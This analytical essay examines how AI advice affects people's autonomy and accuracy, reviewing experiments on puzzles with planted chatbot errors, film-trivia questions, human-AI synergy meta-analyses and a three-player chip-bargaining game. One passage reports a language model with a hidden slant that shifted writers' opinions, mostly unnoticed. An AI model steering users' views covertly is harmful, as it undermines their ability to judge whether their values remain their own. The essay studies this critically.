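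An investor who follows a tool because she has concluded that she is hopeless with money is making a decision that is less her own, even if her portfolio is good. The decision is more her own if she follows advice selectively and can reject a confident recommendation as wrong for her. Avoiding the tool doesn't settle whether she is deciding for herself, since she may avoid it because she trusts her own judgment or because she feels too foolish to ask it anything.

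### When deferring is one's own decision

A patient with a serious infection takes the antibiotic her doctor chooses. She can't assess the pharmacology, but she wants to recover, has good reason to think the doctor knows how to treat her, and can ask questions or refuse. Few people would say she has given up her autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that anyone who acts has to treat her own judgement as authoritative, even if she judges only that she should do what someone else advises.

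Raz's work on authority helps show when a judgement to defer is sound. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asked what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. *The Service Conception* sets out two of his conditions. Following the authority must help a person act better on the reasons that already apply to her, and the matter must be one where acting on those reasons is more important than deciding for herself. An investor who picks more good funds by following a tool than she would alone meets the first condition. The second probably holds for comparing fees and fails for deciding whether to own shares in arms makers, so she could sensibly defer to the tool on fees and decide about arms makers herself.

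The comparison with the doctor weakens if she can't judge the adviser's reliability. Buijsman and colleagues argue that most tools give some sign when they fail. A broken shovel is visibly broken, radiologists know that a scan will be inaccurate if the patient breathes at the wrong moment, and pilots learn how to respond to each warning light. An AI system usually gives no such sign, and it can be wildly wrong while reporting high confidence. Its users therefore don't feel the doubt that would prompt them to check, and they can't reliably tell when their decisions serve their own values.

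This argument proves less than it may seem to, because the patient can't spot most of her doctor's misdiagnoses either. She relies on the doctor's training and licence, and on the chance of a second opinion. Likewise, an investor can have good reason to follow a tool as a general policy if someone independent has checked its record on cases like hers, even if she could never identify its individual mistakes. But without signs of failure, she can't judge well when to follow it and when not to. Buijsman and colleagues propose warnings, for example when a case differs greatly from the system's training data, but they acknowledge that evidence for the idea is still lacking.

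Deference also fails when a person doesn't know she is deferring. Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model that favoured one side. The writers' opinions moved towards that side. Only 10 percent detected the model's bias when it matched their existing view, and 30 percent when it contradicted that view. Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if she could in principle become aware of it, since otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is. The experiment supports a more modest conclusion, because most of the writers didn't notice the bias but might well have recognised it if somebody had pointed it out.

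An adviser can substitute its own values for the person's. A patient may rely on his doctor for the death rate of an operation, but he knows what returning to work is worth to him. If the doctor decides that a longer life must matter more, the patient is no longer deferring only on medicine. An investment tool does something similar if it assumes that an investor who asks for the "best" fund wants the highest expected return, when she would accept a lower return to worry less. The assumption may also benefit someone else, such as a broker who earns a fee on each trade. *Supporting Human Autonomy in AI Systems* warns that people often mistake algorithms that represent third parties' interests for impartial extensions of themselves.

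AI advice can replace a person's values without anyone intending it. Prunkl, in *Human Autonomy at Risk?*, discusses adaptive preferences, in which people unconsciously come to want what is available. An investor whose tool can compare only listed funds may slowly lose interest in paying off her mortgage or putting money into her sister's bakery. Buijsman and colleagues consider changed values a worse problem than lost skill. Removing the AI may be enough to restore a skill, but someone whose values have changed may not think anything needs fixing.

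### Refusing good advice

When shown that the tool would do better, non-adopters can reply that the decision is theirs and that refusing good advice is a way of exercising autonomy. This reply has some support in medical ethics. Wall notes the common view that a physician must respect a patient's autonomous refusal of life-saving treatment, even when treatment would clearly be best for her. He also accepts that people can be autonomous when they choose the less valuable option.

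One objection is that a refusal made in ignorance serves the person badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* lists understanding the facts and appreciating what they mean for oneself among the elements doctors look for when they assess whether a patient can refuse treatment. Suppose an investor rejects a fund of several hundred companies because she thinks she will lose everything if one of them fails. She may fully endorse her caution, so Frankfurt's account gives no grounds for faulting her decision. But she wants to protect her savings, and her mistake leads her to leave them where inflation erodes them.

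The reply and the objection are compatible, because one concerns whether others may override her and the other concerns whether her choice is good for her. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds both concerns in John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty. Mill's argument from people's welfare creates only a presumption against interfering with their choices, while his argument from the value of free choice is stronger but still permits some kinds of interference. Raz held that autonomy has value only in the pursuit of what is good, a claim that *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* rejects as too strong.

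In the investor's case, correcting her mistake about the fund and then leaving the choice to her respects both concerns. If she still refuses because she hates watching prices fall, she has a reason that the tool can't refute. The same standard should apply to accepting advice. Someone who buys the fund because she thinks it can't lose money has also decided in ignorance, even if the advice was good.

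### Signs of autonomy that studies can check

Autonomy depends partly on the system. *Ethics in conversation* (2023) lists five goals for Dora, an AI voice agent used in healthcare. Dora should not deceive people or nudge them into behaviour they wouldn't rationally endorse, and it should decide on grounds they would consider relevant. People should also be able to give informed consent and to intervene. A system could meet all five goals and still have users who follow it without thinking, so researchers also need to look for signs of autonomy in the users.

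One question is whether people know that the advice influenced them. If researchers record each person's estimate before giving advice, they can compare how much the estimate changed with how much that person thinks it changed. Researchers who only assign recommendations at random can show that a group underestimates the influence, but not which members do.

Another sign that a decision is a person's own is that they can give their own reasons for it. An investor who mentions the cost of repairing her roof is adding a reason that the tool's explanation left out, whereas one who repeats the explanation may have understood it or only remembered it. Because people can invent reasons afterwards, a better check is to change a relevant fact. For example, researchers could tell the investor that the fee for the fund she chose has tripled and see whether she reconsiders.

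Researchers can also test whether people can still decide once the AI is taken away. In a study that Buijsman and colleagues describe, students wrote better peer reviews with AI prompts, but their comments became shorter and more generic when the prompts stopped. In another study, financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to work without it. These are warning signs of deskilling, though the first study didn't follow students over the long term and the second relied on self-reports. Losing a skill also doesn't always reduce autonomy in a way that matters. The patient couldn't have chosen her own antibiotic, and Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer may reasonably give up some unaided coding ability. An investor's autonomy depends less on being able to calculate compound interest than on knowing what she is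 saving for.

The last sign is that people don't regret the choice later. Researchers should ask about regret before the outcome is known, or compare people with similar outcomes, because otherwise regret over a falling market will look like lost autonomy. Even then, an investor may be content because the tool has changed what she wants. To reduce that problem, researchers can tell a random half of the participants how the tool chose its recommendations, including who profits from them, and then ask everyone whether they would make the same choice again.

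## Experiments on questions with a right answer

In the standard experiment on questions with a known answer, such as logic puzzles or whether a hotel review is fake, some people answer alone and others answer with an AI's help, or the same people do both. The researchers know when the AI is right because they have either recorded its answers or instructed it to get some questions wrong.

When questions have a right answer, researchers can compare the accuracy of people working alone, the AI alone, and people who see the AI's advice. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people working alone judged 55 percent of the reviews correctly, the AI judged 73 percent correctly, and people who saw the AI's verdicts judged 69 percent correctly. The AI's verdicts raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but they would have gained another 4 by copying every verdict.

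### Comparing people, AI and the two together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They called it human augmentation when people with AI did better than people alone, and human-AI synergy when people with AI also did better than the AI alone. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary, because the experiments scored performance in different ways.

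On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 percent of people without it. But people with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better, so leaving the whole task to the stronger of the two would have produced better results on average.

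The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When the AI did better, as on hotel reviews, the combination scored 0.54 standard deviations below the AI alone, and when people did better, it scored 0.46 standard deviations above people alone. The hotel-review researchers ran the same design on pictures of birds, using the same participant pool and an equally accurate AI. People alone scored 81 percent, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 90 percent.

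Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. Some of the pattern probably also arises because an AI that is much more accurate than the people it advises makes few mistakes for them to correct, while giving them many chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

The type of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the pair did 0.19 better, but this gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no reliable difference. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision, so these averages describe AI advisers and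 are weak evidence about AI coaches or delegates.

Most of those systems were older than today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the figures. By late October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone and 0.35 below the better of people alone and AI alone. The shortfall looks larger than in the 2024 analysis, but the margins of error overlap.

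Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone, and those experiments may be unusual. The researchers also used only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to test older models, and they checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. Still, the same pattern appeared in two sets of experiments that barely overlapped and tested different generations of AI.

### Puzzles with a faulty chatbot

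Averages like these mix questions the AI got right with questions it got wrong, so they can't show whether people lost accuracy by accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) separated the two cases by controlling the AI's answers.

They used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

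In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone, and 238 others could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale. People could ignore the chatbot, and they typed their own final answers.

| | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
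| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, and wrong | 31.5% |

These figures include the nearly half of puzzles for which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot had no effect on those, its effect where people did consult it was about twice as large, a gain of 46 points when it was right and a loss of 27 when it was wrong. People who consulted it followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones, so they could only partly tell the two apart.

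Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it. Across three experiments with 1,372 people, when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73 percent of the time, which the researchers counted as surrender. They overrode the chatbot and answered correctly in 20 percent of these cases, and overrode it but were still wrong in the other 7 percent.

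The data don't fully support the label "surrender". The planted mistakes were the ones people tend to make unaided, and people without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who worked through a puzzle, reached the tempting wrong answer and then saw the chatbot give the same one would count as having surrendered. Shaw and Nave didn't record a first answer, so they can't distinguish that person from someone who copied without thinking. The fall in accuracy from 46 to 31 percent is firmer evidence, because they assigned access to the chatbot at random.

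People with the chatbot were also more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident.

The second experiment allows a rough comparison between people who use AI and people who don't. All 485 participants had access to the chatbot on all but one puzzle, but 170 of them opened it once or never, while the other 315 opened it at least twice. About half of the participants had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had no time limit. In the group without a limit, people who hardly used the chatbot got 51.5 percent of puzzles right. The regular users got 80 percent right when the chatbot was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Because the chatbot was wrong half the time, they averaged about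 50 percent, roughly the same as the people who hardly used it.

In the group with 30 seconds per puzzle, people who hardly used the chatbot got 34 percent right, while regular users averaged about 42 percent. Even an unreliable chatbot may be worth consulting if the alternative is a rushed guess. But people chose how much to use it, and the regular users already trusted AI more and enjoyed hard thinking slightly less, though they did equally well on a short intelligence test.

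In the third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid half of the participants for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether their answer was right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, the payment and feedback raised the share of wrong answers they rejected from 20 to 42 percent, and the share of right answers they accepted from 88 to 92 percent. They became warier and also better at telling good advice from bad. Even so, they got only 46 percent of puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64 percent when they had to solve a puzzle without it.

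### Saying "I don't know"

Outside the laboratory, people can often decline to decide. For example, an investor who knows nothing about a fund can leave her money where it is. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tests whether access to AI makes people less willing to decline to decide.

The researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total, and asked everyone the same six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle or the vehicle a character drives. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. The researchers picked details that online text seldom mentions, so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would answer nearly every question wrong.

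In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, compared with 6 percent for people who could consult the model. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with prerecorded wrong answers. This time, people declined to answer 44 percent of the questions without AI and 3 percent with it.

In the experiments described so far, participants lost nothing for a wrong answer. In the other three, Marcoccia and colleagues paid half of the participants 10 cents for each right answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, and left their pay unchanged when they declined to answer. The figures below give the share of questions without AI first, then with it.

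| Experiment | Payment | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, with confidence ratings | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| AI on request, with payment reminders | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

Across the unpaid groups, accuracy fell from 27.5 percent without AI to 9.2 percent with it. People with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up correct answers they would have reached without it. Confidence, measured in only one experiment, rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 among unpaid participants and from 38 to 74 among paid ones.

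Paying people for accuracy reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. When people could choose whether to consult the AI, payment lowered the number of questions on which they did so, from about 5.4 of six to 4.9 in one experiment and from 5.3 to 4.5 in another. Among people with AI available, payment raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points. It also raised the rate at which they declined to answer by about 6 points in the two experiments that reminded them of the payment rule before every question, but hardly changed that rate in the experiment that stated the rule only at the start.

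Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would do less to encourage people to say "I don't know" when AI was available, but they found no sign of this. It also made little difference whether people had asked for the advice. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared beside every question, much as AI summaries now appear above search results, and almost nobody in the unpaid group declined to answer.

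The payment rule lets us measure the lost caution in money. In the experiment with reminders, anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing. People without AI got 27 percent right and about 32 percent wrong, and lost roughly 3 cents over six questions. People with AI got 16 percent right and about 76 percent wrong, and lost about 36 cents.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants who stopped answering "I don't know" can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But this judges the decision by its outcome, since participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen the questions to make the model fail. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three got the vehicle question wrong but were often right on the others. Someone used to those models had good reason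 to expect a correct answer about a cartoon turtle. The effect of payment is better evidence of carelessness. People with money at stake followed the model's recorded answers less, though the answers were the same for everyone, which suggests that some unpaid participants had doubts they didn't bother to act on.

Marcoccia and colleagues note that in older experiments, people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view. The procedure may partly explain the difference. Researchers in that tradition usually ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, and people may cling to that first answer. In the film and puzzle experiments, people could see the AI's answer before committing to their own, as they can with a chatbot at home.

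### Confidence after rejecting advice

Access to AI can make people overconfident even when it helps them. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes a study in which people with AI scored better than people without it but overestimated how well they had done. Paying them didn't correct the error, and they were highly confident whether they were right or wrong.

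Advice that contradicts someone's answer seems to have the opposite effect. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School published an experiment on this in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes the procedure. Each of 440 people had a short conversation with another player and decided how much money to give them. They then predicted how much the other player had given in return and rated their confidence. The researchers then set an estimate above or below each person's prediction, presented it as an AI's, and asked for a final prediction.

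Confidence fell after people received the advice, and it fell more among those who rejected the advice than among those who accepted it. Someone who follows advice selectively may therefore keep her own answer but trust it less. An investor who rejects a recommendation to sell and then worries about it for a week may find the next recommendation harder to reject, though the experiment didn't follow participants long enough to test this.

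Differences in initial confidence could also explain the gap. Among participants whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48 percent of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14 percent of those with high confidence. So the people who rejected the advice probably started out more confident. That left more room for their confidence to fall, and unusually high ratings tend to drop when people give them a second time. The experiment had no group that rated its confidence twice without seeing any advice, so it can't show how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

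Some loss of confidence is also reasonable. Disagreement from a competent adviser is evidence that you might be wrong, and participants could not have known that this estimate contained no information. In the film experiments, by contrast, many people had no answer of their own for the AI to contradict. Their confidence may have risen because the AI gave them something to write where they might have left a blank.

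### What planted errors can't show

When researchers force an AI to be wrong, they measure how vulnerable people are to its mistakes. They don't measure how much people lose on average by using a current model, which depends on how often it is wrong. Shaw and Nave's first experiment shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a chatbot gives the right answer to a share p of the puzzles, and people respond to right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment. Then

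expected accuracy = 71.0p + 31.5(1 − p)

Without the chatbot, people scored 45.8 percent on the puzzles, so access to it helps on average if it is right on more than about 36 percent of them. With a chatbot that is right 95 percent of the time, people would score about 69 percent, 23 points better than alone. That is still 26 points below the chatbot's own score, mainly because people consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. Their behaviour would therefore look like underreliance if the chatbot were good, even though it looks like overreliance when the chatbot is faulty.

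These figures are only illustrative, since people might consult a better chatbot more often or check it less. The film experiments don't allow even this rough calculation, because nobody in them received reliably correct advice.

Planted mistakes may also fall on different questions from the ones a model would get wrong on its own. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong on a random half of the puzzles, including many that a participant could have solved. If a model's own mistakes are mostly on questions that people would also get wrong, people who follow it lose fewer answers they would have got right.

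Researchers can avoid both problems by recording an AI's accuracy instead of setting it. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. Working alone, people got 55.5 percent right, GPT-4o got 71 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, got 39 percent. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 points, and that working with even the smaller model raised it by 16.

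People switched from a right answer to a wrong one on an estimated 9 percent of questions with GPT-4o and 12 percent with the small model. But they switched from wrong to right more often, on 29 percent of questions with GPT-4o and 25 percent with the small model. Their accuracy also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people saw an AI's answer and explanation but couldn't reply. People with AI did worse than people without it on every question the AI got wrong, and they achieved only 21 to 38 percent of the gain that perfect selection would have brought. The researchers attribute the difference to conversation, which lets people question and correct the AI. That may explain it, but so might differences in tasks, models and participants between the two datasets. A model that fails a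 question when tested alone may also answer it correctly in a conversation, so some of the gains on "unsolvable" questions may have come from people accepting the AI's correct answers.

Most of these experiments are also too short to show whether people learn an AI's weaknesses, and they can't show what people would do if they could check its advice. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use other aids, and Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether theirs looked elsewhere. In practice, an investor can check a tool's claim about a fee against the fund's own documents, if she thinks to.

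Quiz questions also reveal little about autonomy, because someone who lets a chatbot tell her the colour of a turtle gives up no control over her life. But the unearned confidence might carry over to bigger decisions, where a person who feels sure of a chatbot's answer has less reason to ask whether it suits her.

Vulnerability matters most when an AI's mistakes are rare but serious, or when somebody has tampered with it. Suppose one in every 200 of an investment tool's recommendations would lose an investor $5,000, and she follows four in five of those bad recommendations. Her average loss is $20 per recommendation, and her gains from the tool's good advice may easily cover that. If someone alters the tool so that it makes the same mistake in one of every ten recommendations, the average loss rises to $400. Experiments with planted errors can estimate what share of bad recommendations she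 would follow, at least for similar tasks, but how often the tool makes such mistakes must be estimated from its record on decisions like hers.

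## A trading experiment in which people chose whether to use the AI

In the puzzle and film experiments, each participant answered questions alone. A trader's result also depends on other people, who can refuse her offers and make their own. In *Choose Your Agent* (February 2026), Zhu and colleagues at Harvard and Google DeepMind studied AI help in that setting, comparing an adviser, a coach and a delegate. Participants bargained in groups of three for real money and decided on every turn whether to use the AI.

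### The chip game

The game comes from an earlier study by several of the same researchers, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which compared people with computer players. Each player starts with ten chips in each of four colours: green, red, blue and purple. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. Chips of the other colours are worth between 10 cents and a dollar each, but their values differ from player to player, and players see only their own. Everyone can see how many chips the others hold.

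In each of three rounds, every player makes one offer, such as four red chips for four blue ones. The other two players privately accept or decline, and if both accept, the computer randomly picks one of them to make the trade.

Suppose Maya values red chips at 20 cents each and blue chips at 80, while Tom values red at 70 cents and blue at 30. Maya offers four red chips for four blue ones, and Tom accepts. Maya gives up chips worth 80 cents to her and receives chips worth $3.20, so she gains $2.40. Tom gives up $1.20 and receives $2.80, so he gains $1.60. Their combined gain of $4 is the trade's joint surplus. Both gain because each colour has moved to the person who values it more.

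Maya and Tom could have raised their joint surplus to $10 by swapping all ten red chips for all ten blue ones. That would be the largest possible surplus if they were the only players and red and blue were the only colours. Zhu and colleagues score a group by dividing its surplus by the largest possible surplus, so the four-for-four swap would score 0.40. They score each player by dividing the player's gain by the same group maximum, which gives Maya 0.24 and Tom 0.16.

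The 243 participants formed 81 groups. Each group played three games in random order, each with a different kind of AI help. The adviser suggested offers, the coach commented on offers that players drafted, and the delegate made offers that its user couldn't stop. All three also helped with answering offers. Players chose on every turn whether to use the AI, so they delegated only one move at a time. They couldn't tell whether the other players were using it.

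Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, provided all three kinds of help. Zhu and colleagues describe it as better than people at this game, but that depended on their instructions. In Qian and colleagues' tests, which used plainer instructions, the model played poorly, and about nine in ten of its offers swapped one chip for one chip. Zhu and colleagues instructed it to avoid such cautious trades.

### What access to the AI changed

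Zhu and colleagues compared each kind of help with groups that had played without AI.

| Help available | Group score | Difference from no AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.537 | | |
| Adviser | 0.543 | +0.006 | 0.89 |
| Coach | 0.563 | +0.026 | 0.51 |
| Delegate | 0.621 | +0.084 | 0.033 |

These are intention-to-treat effects, because they include players who had access to the AI but didn't use it. The adviser and the coach had no detectable effect. Access to the delegate raised the score by about 16 percent. If the delegate made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 3 times in 100. But making three comparisons increases the odds that at least one will look striking by chance, and after the researchers corrected for this, the p-value rose to 0.10. The result is suggestive but misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

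People playing without AI could have done much better. A program that Qian and colleagues wrote for this game scored 0.73 when it played against copies of itself.

The groups without AI came from Qian and colleagues' study, not from random assignment. Zhu and colleagues state that the rules, recruitment and pay were identical, but they give the base payment as $10, whereas Qian and colleagues report $4. Zhu and colleagues also describe 72 baseline groups, but that was the total across three versions of the game. Only 24 groups, playing two games each, used all four colours. Those 24 groups scored 0.54, which matches the baseline, and the reported margin of error also fits 48 games, so the mistake seems to be in the description of the number of groups, not in the calculation.

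Practice might account for part of the gain, because only the groups with AI played a third game. They scored about 0.56 in their first and second games and 0.61 in their third. The rise could be chance, but if it came from practice, it added roughly 0.02 to each kind of help's lead over the baseline.

Comparisons among the three kinds of help avoid these problems because every group played with all three in random order. Groups scored 0.078 higher with the delegate than with the adviser, and 0.058 higher than with the coach. These gaps are about 2.3 and 1.7 standard errors, based on a rough calculation from the reported spread of scores. This is fair evidence that the delegate beat the adviser, and weaker evidence that it beat the coach.

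The paper also reports individual gains of 0.028 with the delegate, 0.009 with the coach and 0.002 with the adviser. Because the three players' scores add up to the group's score, each individual estimate is the group estimate divided by three and adds no independent support.

### The "human filter"

All three conditions used the same model, but only the delegate improved results. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a "human filter". Offers that came from the AI created more joint surplus than offers people made unaided, but people with an adviser or a coach ignored or altered much of the help. People with the delegate could decline to use it, but they couldn't alter its offers.

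Players were selective in using the AI's help. Those who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29 percent of the time before sending it, making the trade smaller in 49 percent of those cases and larger in 37 percent. With the coach, only 31 percent changed their draft offer after reading its comments. When players drafted an answer to someone else's offer, they kept their first decision to accept or decline 96 percent of the time.

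The 96 percent figure may exaggerate how stubborn the players were. The researchers note that players kept their answers even when the coach recommended the opposite, but the figure appears to include cases in which the coach agreed with them.

The trading figures fit the filter explanation less well.

| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers made with the AI's help | 54.9% | 43.4% | 48.5% |
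| Offers that led to a trade | 44.4% | 51.0% | 48.3% |
| Number of trades | 324 | 372 | 352 |
| Joint surplus per trade | $2.94 | $2.82 | $3.20 |
| Joint surplus per trade when the offer was made without AI | $2.68 | $2.75 | $3.11 |

Players used the adviser for more of their offers than they used the delegate, but they sent only 71 percent of its suggestions unchanged. As a result, about 39 percent of all offers in adviser games came straight from the AI, a modest difference from the roughly 49 percent in delegate games. The edits were also modest, shrinking trades by an average of 0.58 chips when a typical AI-assisted offer involved 12 or 13.

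The clearest difference is in trades that began with an unaided offer, where people had no AI advice on the offer to filter. These trades created an average of $3.11 in delegate games but only $2.68 in adviser games. In adviser games, 158 of the 324 trades came from AI-assisted offers. Since the overall average in those games was $2.94, the AI-assisted trades must have created about $3.20 each, as much as the average trade in delegate games. The adviser's suggestions seem to have kept most of their value after people edited them.

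The adviser may have failed partly because it made people choosier. Players who used it accepted 40 percent of offers, compared with 50 percent for those who didn't. Delegate games produced 9 percent more trades than adviser games, and the average trade was worth 9 percent more, so the delegate's lead came about equally from the number of trades and their value.

The interface also put the adviser and the coach at a disadvantage. Players had 60 seconds for each turn, and the AI took an average of 10.6 seconds to reply. Players using the delegate had nothing left to do once it made its offer, but those using the coach had to draft an offer, wait, read the comments, revise the offer and send it, which took about 35 to 40 seconds. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the delay may have pushed people to make quick decisions of their own. This may be why people ignored some of the advice, especially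 the coach's. An investor with a day to consider a recommendation wouldn't be under that pressure.

### Players who made their own offers

Some players had an AI available but never used it to make an offer. Zhu and colleagues call them non-adopters, but the label is imprecise because these players could still use the AI on most of their turns. A non-adopter could ask it for help with all six of her answers, or have the delegate give them.

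| | Average individual score | Difference from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Players in games without AI | 0.179 | |
| Non-adopters in adviser games | 0.162 | −0.017 |
| Non-adopters in coach games | 0.191 | +0.012 |
| Non-adopters in delegate games | 0.218 | +0.039 |
| Users in delegate games | 0.201 | +0.022 |

In delegate games, people who chose not to use the AI scored higher than those who did. The non-users' lead over the baseline could be due to chance (p = 0.054, or 0.16 after correction). The users' lead was smaller and even less certain (p = 0.15). In adviser and coach games, non-users showed no detectable gain.

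Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate acted as a "market maker", offering everyone larger and better trades. People who accepted the delegate's offers did tend to gain more than those who accepted other offers, while the person who had delegated gained slightly less on average. If this explanation is right, people who did not use the AI benefited when their opponents did.

But non-adopters chose not to use the delegate, and they may have been better bargainers to begin with. The evidence for this is weak. Participants who said afterwards that they would rather play without any AI rated the session 2.71 out of 5 for mental effort, compared with 3.39 among the rest, and people who reported less effort tended to score higher. However, each extra point of effort went with a score just 0.012 lower, so the gap in effort would predict a lead of only about 0.008.

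The results from adviser games count against both explanations. Non-adopters in those games scored slightly below the baseline. If skilled bargainers avoid AI, non-adopters should have done well there too. They should also have done well if good AI offers help everyone, because adviser games produced plenty of good AI offers. Players also did not do detectably better when their opponents used AI for more of their offers. People who refuse a delegate may differ from people who refuse an adviser, or the high score of non-adopters in delegate games may be partly luck.

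The same uncertainty affects Zhu and colleagues' estimate of what the delegate did for the people who used it. Their figures imply that about 65 percent of players used the delegate for at least one offer. If access changed nothing for the other 35 percent, the whole average gain of 0.028 must have gone to the users, which gives them a gain of

0.028 ÷ 0.65 = 0.043

This is a standard adjustment for people who don't take up what a trial offers them. Like the individual estimate, it rescales the group result without adding evidence. Its assumption also conflicts with the market-maker explanation, under which delegates helped non-adopters too. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the figure mixes the effects of a player's own delegation and other people's.

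Working backwards from the published averages shows what each explanation requires.

| | If non-adopters gained nothing from the delegate | If both groups were equally good without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Users' score without AI | 0.158 | 0.179 |
| Users' score in delegate games | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| Users' gain | 0.043 | 0.022 |
| Non-adopters' score without AI | 0.218 | 0.179 |
| Non-adopters' score in delegate games | 0.218 | 0.218 |
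| Non-adopters' gain | 0 | 0.039 |

The data fit the pattern in the middle column, where weaker bargainers used the delegate and closed most of the gap with stronger ones. They also fit the pattern in the right-hand column, where people who used the delegate helped their opponents more than themselves, or a mixture of the two. Zhu and colleagues propose requiring randomly selected players to delegate to distinguish between these explanations.

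Everybody can gain in this game, which matters when applying the result to investing. Maya and Tom both profit because they value the same chips differently, and each knows exactly what a chip is worth to them. When two investors trade a share, they usually disagree about its future price, and one gains what the other misses out on. A bolder AI could still help its user in that market, but it could do much less for everyone else.

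In *Humans in charge of trading robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) gave participants in a simulated asset market trading algorithms that they could run while still trading by hand. In some versions people could stop the algorithms whenever they liked, and in others they couldn't. Mispricing was as large and as frequent as when everyone traded manually. The researchers had expected the algorithms to bring prices closer to what the assets were worth, especially when people had committed to using them.

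### Why people preferred the adviser

After the three games, participants chose the kind of help they would want if they played again. The adviser was the most popular choice at 44 percent, followed by no AI at 21 percent, the delegate at 19 percent and the coach at 15 percent. Many who chose the adviser said it was effective, and some valued keeping control. People who chose the delegate mostly liked that it saved them effort, and one wrote, "I prefer that someone else make the decision."

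Zhu and colleagues call this a mismatch between preference and performance. But staying in control cost players little money. Players in Qian and colleagues' study earned about $4 a game on top of their base pay, so a 16 percent gain would be worth roughly 65 cents. Someone who would give up that amount to make her own trades isn't obviously making a mistake.

The participants also didn't know they were giving up an advantage. The researchers deliberately left the AI's strength out of the instructions, and people played only one game with each kind of help. Group scores varied too much between games (standard deviation about 0.21) for anyone to have noticed an average advantage of 0.084.

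Zhu and colleagues favour algorithm aversion as the explanation, partly because earlier work found that people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust it. They also consider that people may have been unsure how good the AI was. Participants who trusted the AI more before the game used it more, but the correlation was only about 0.25. Because participants never learned how well the AI played, the experiment can't distinguish dislike of handing over control from reasonable doubt about the AI's skill.

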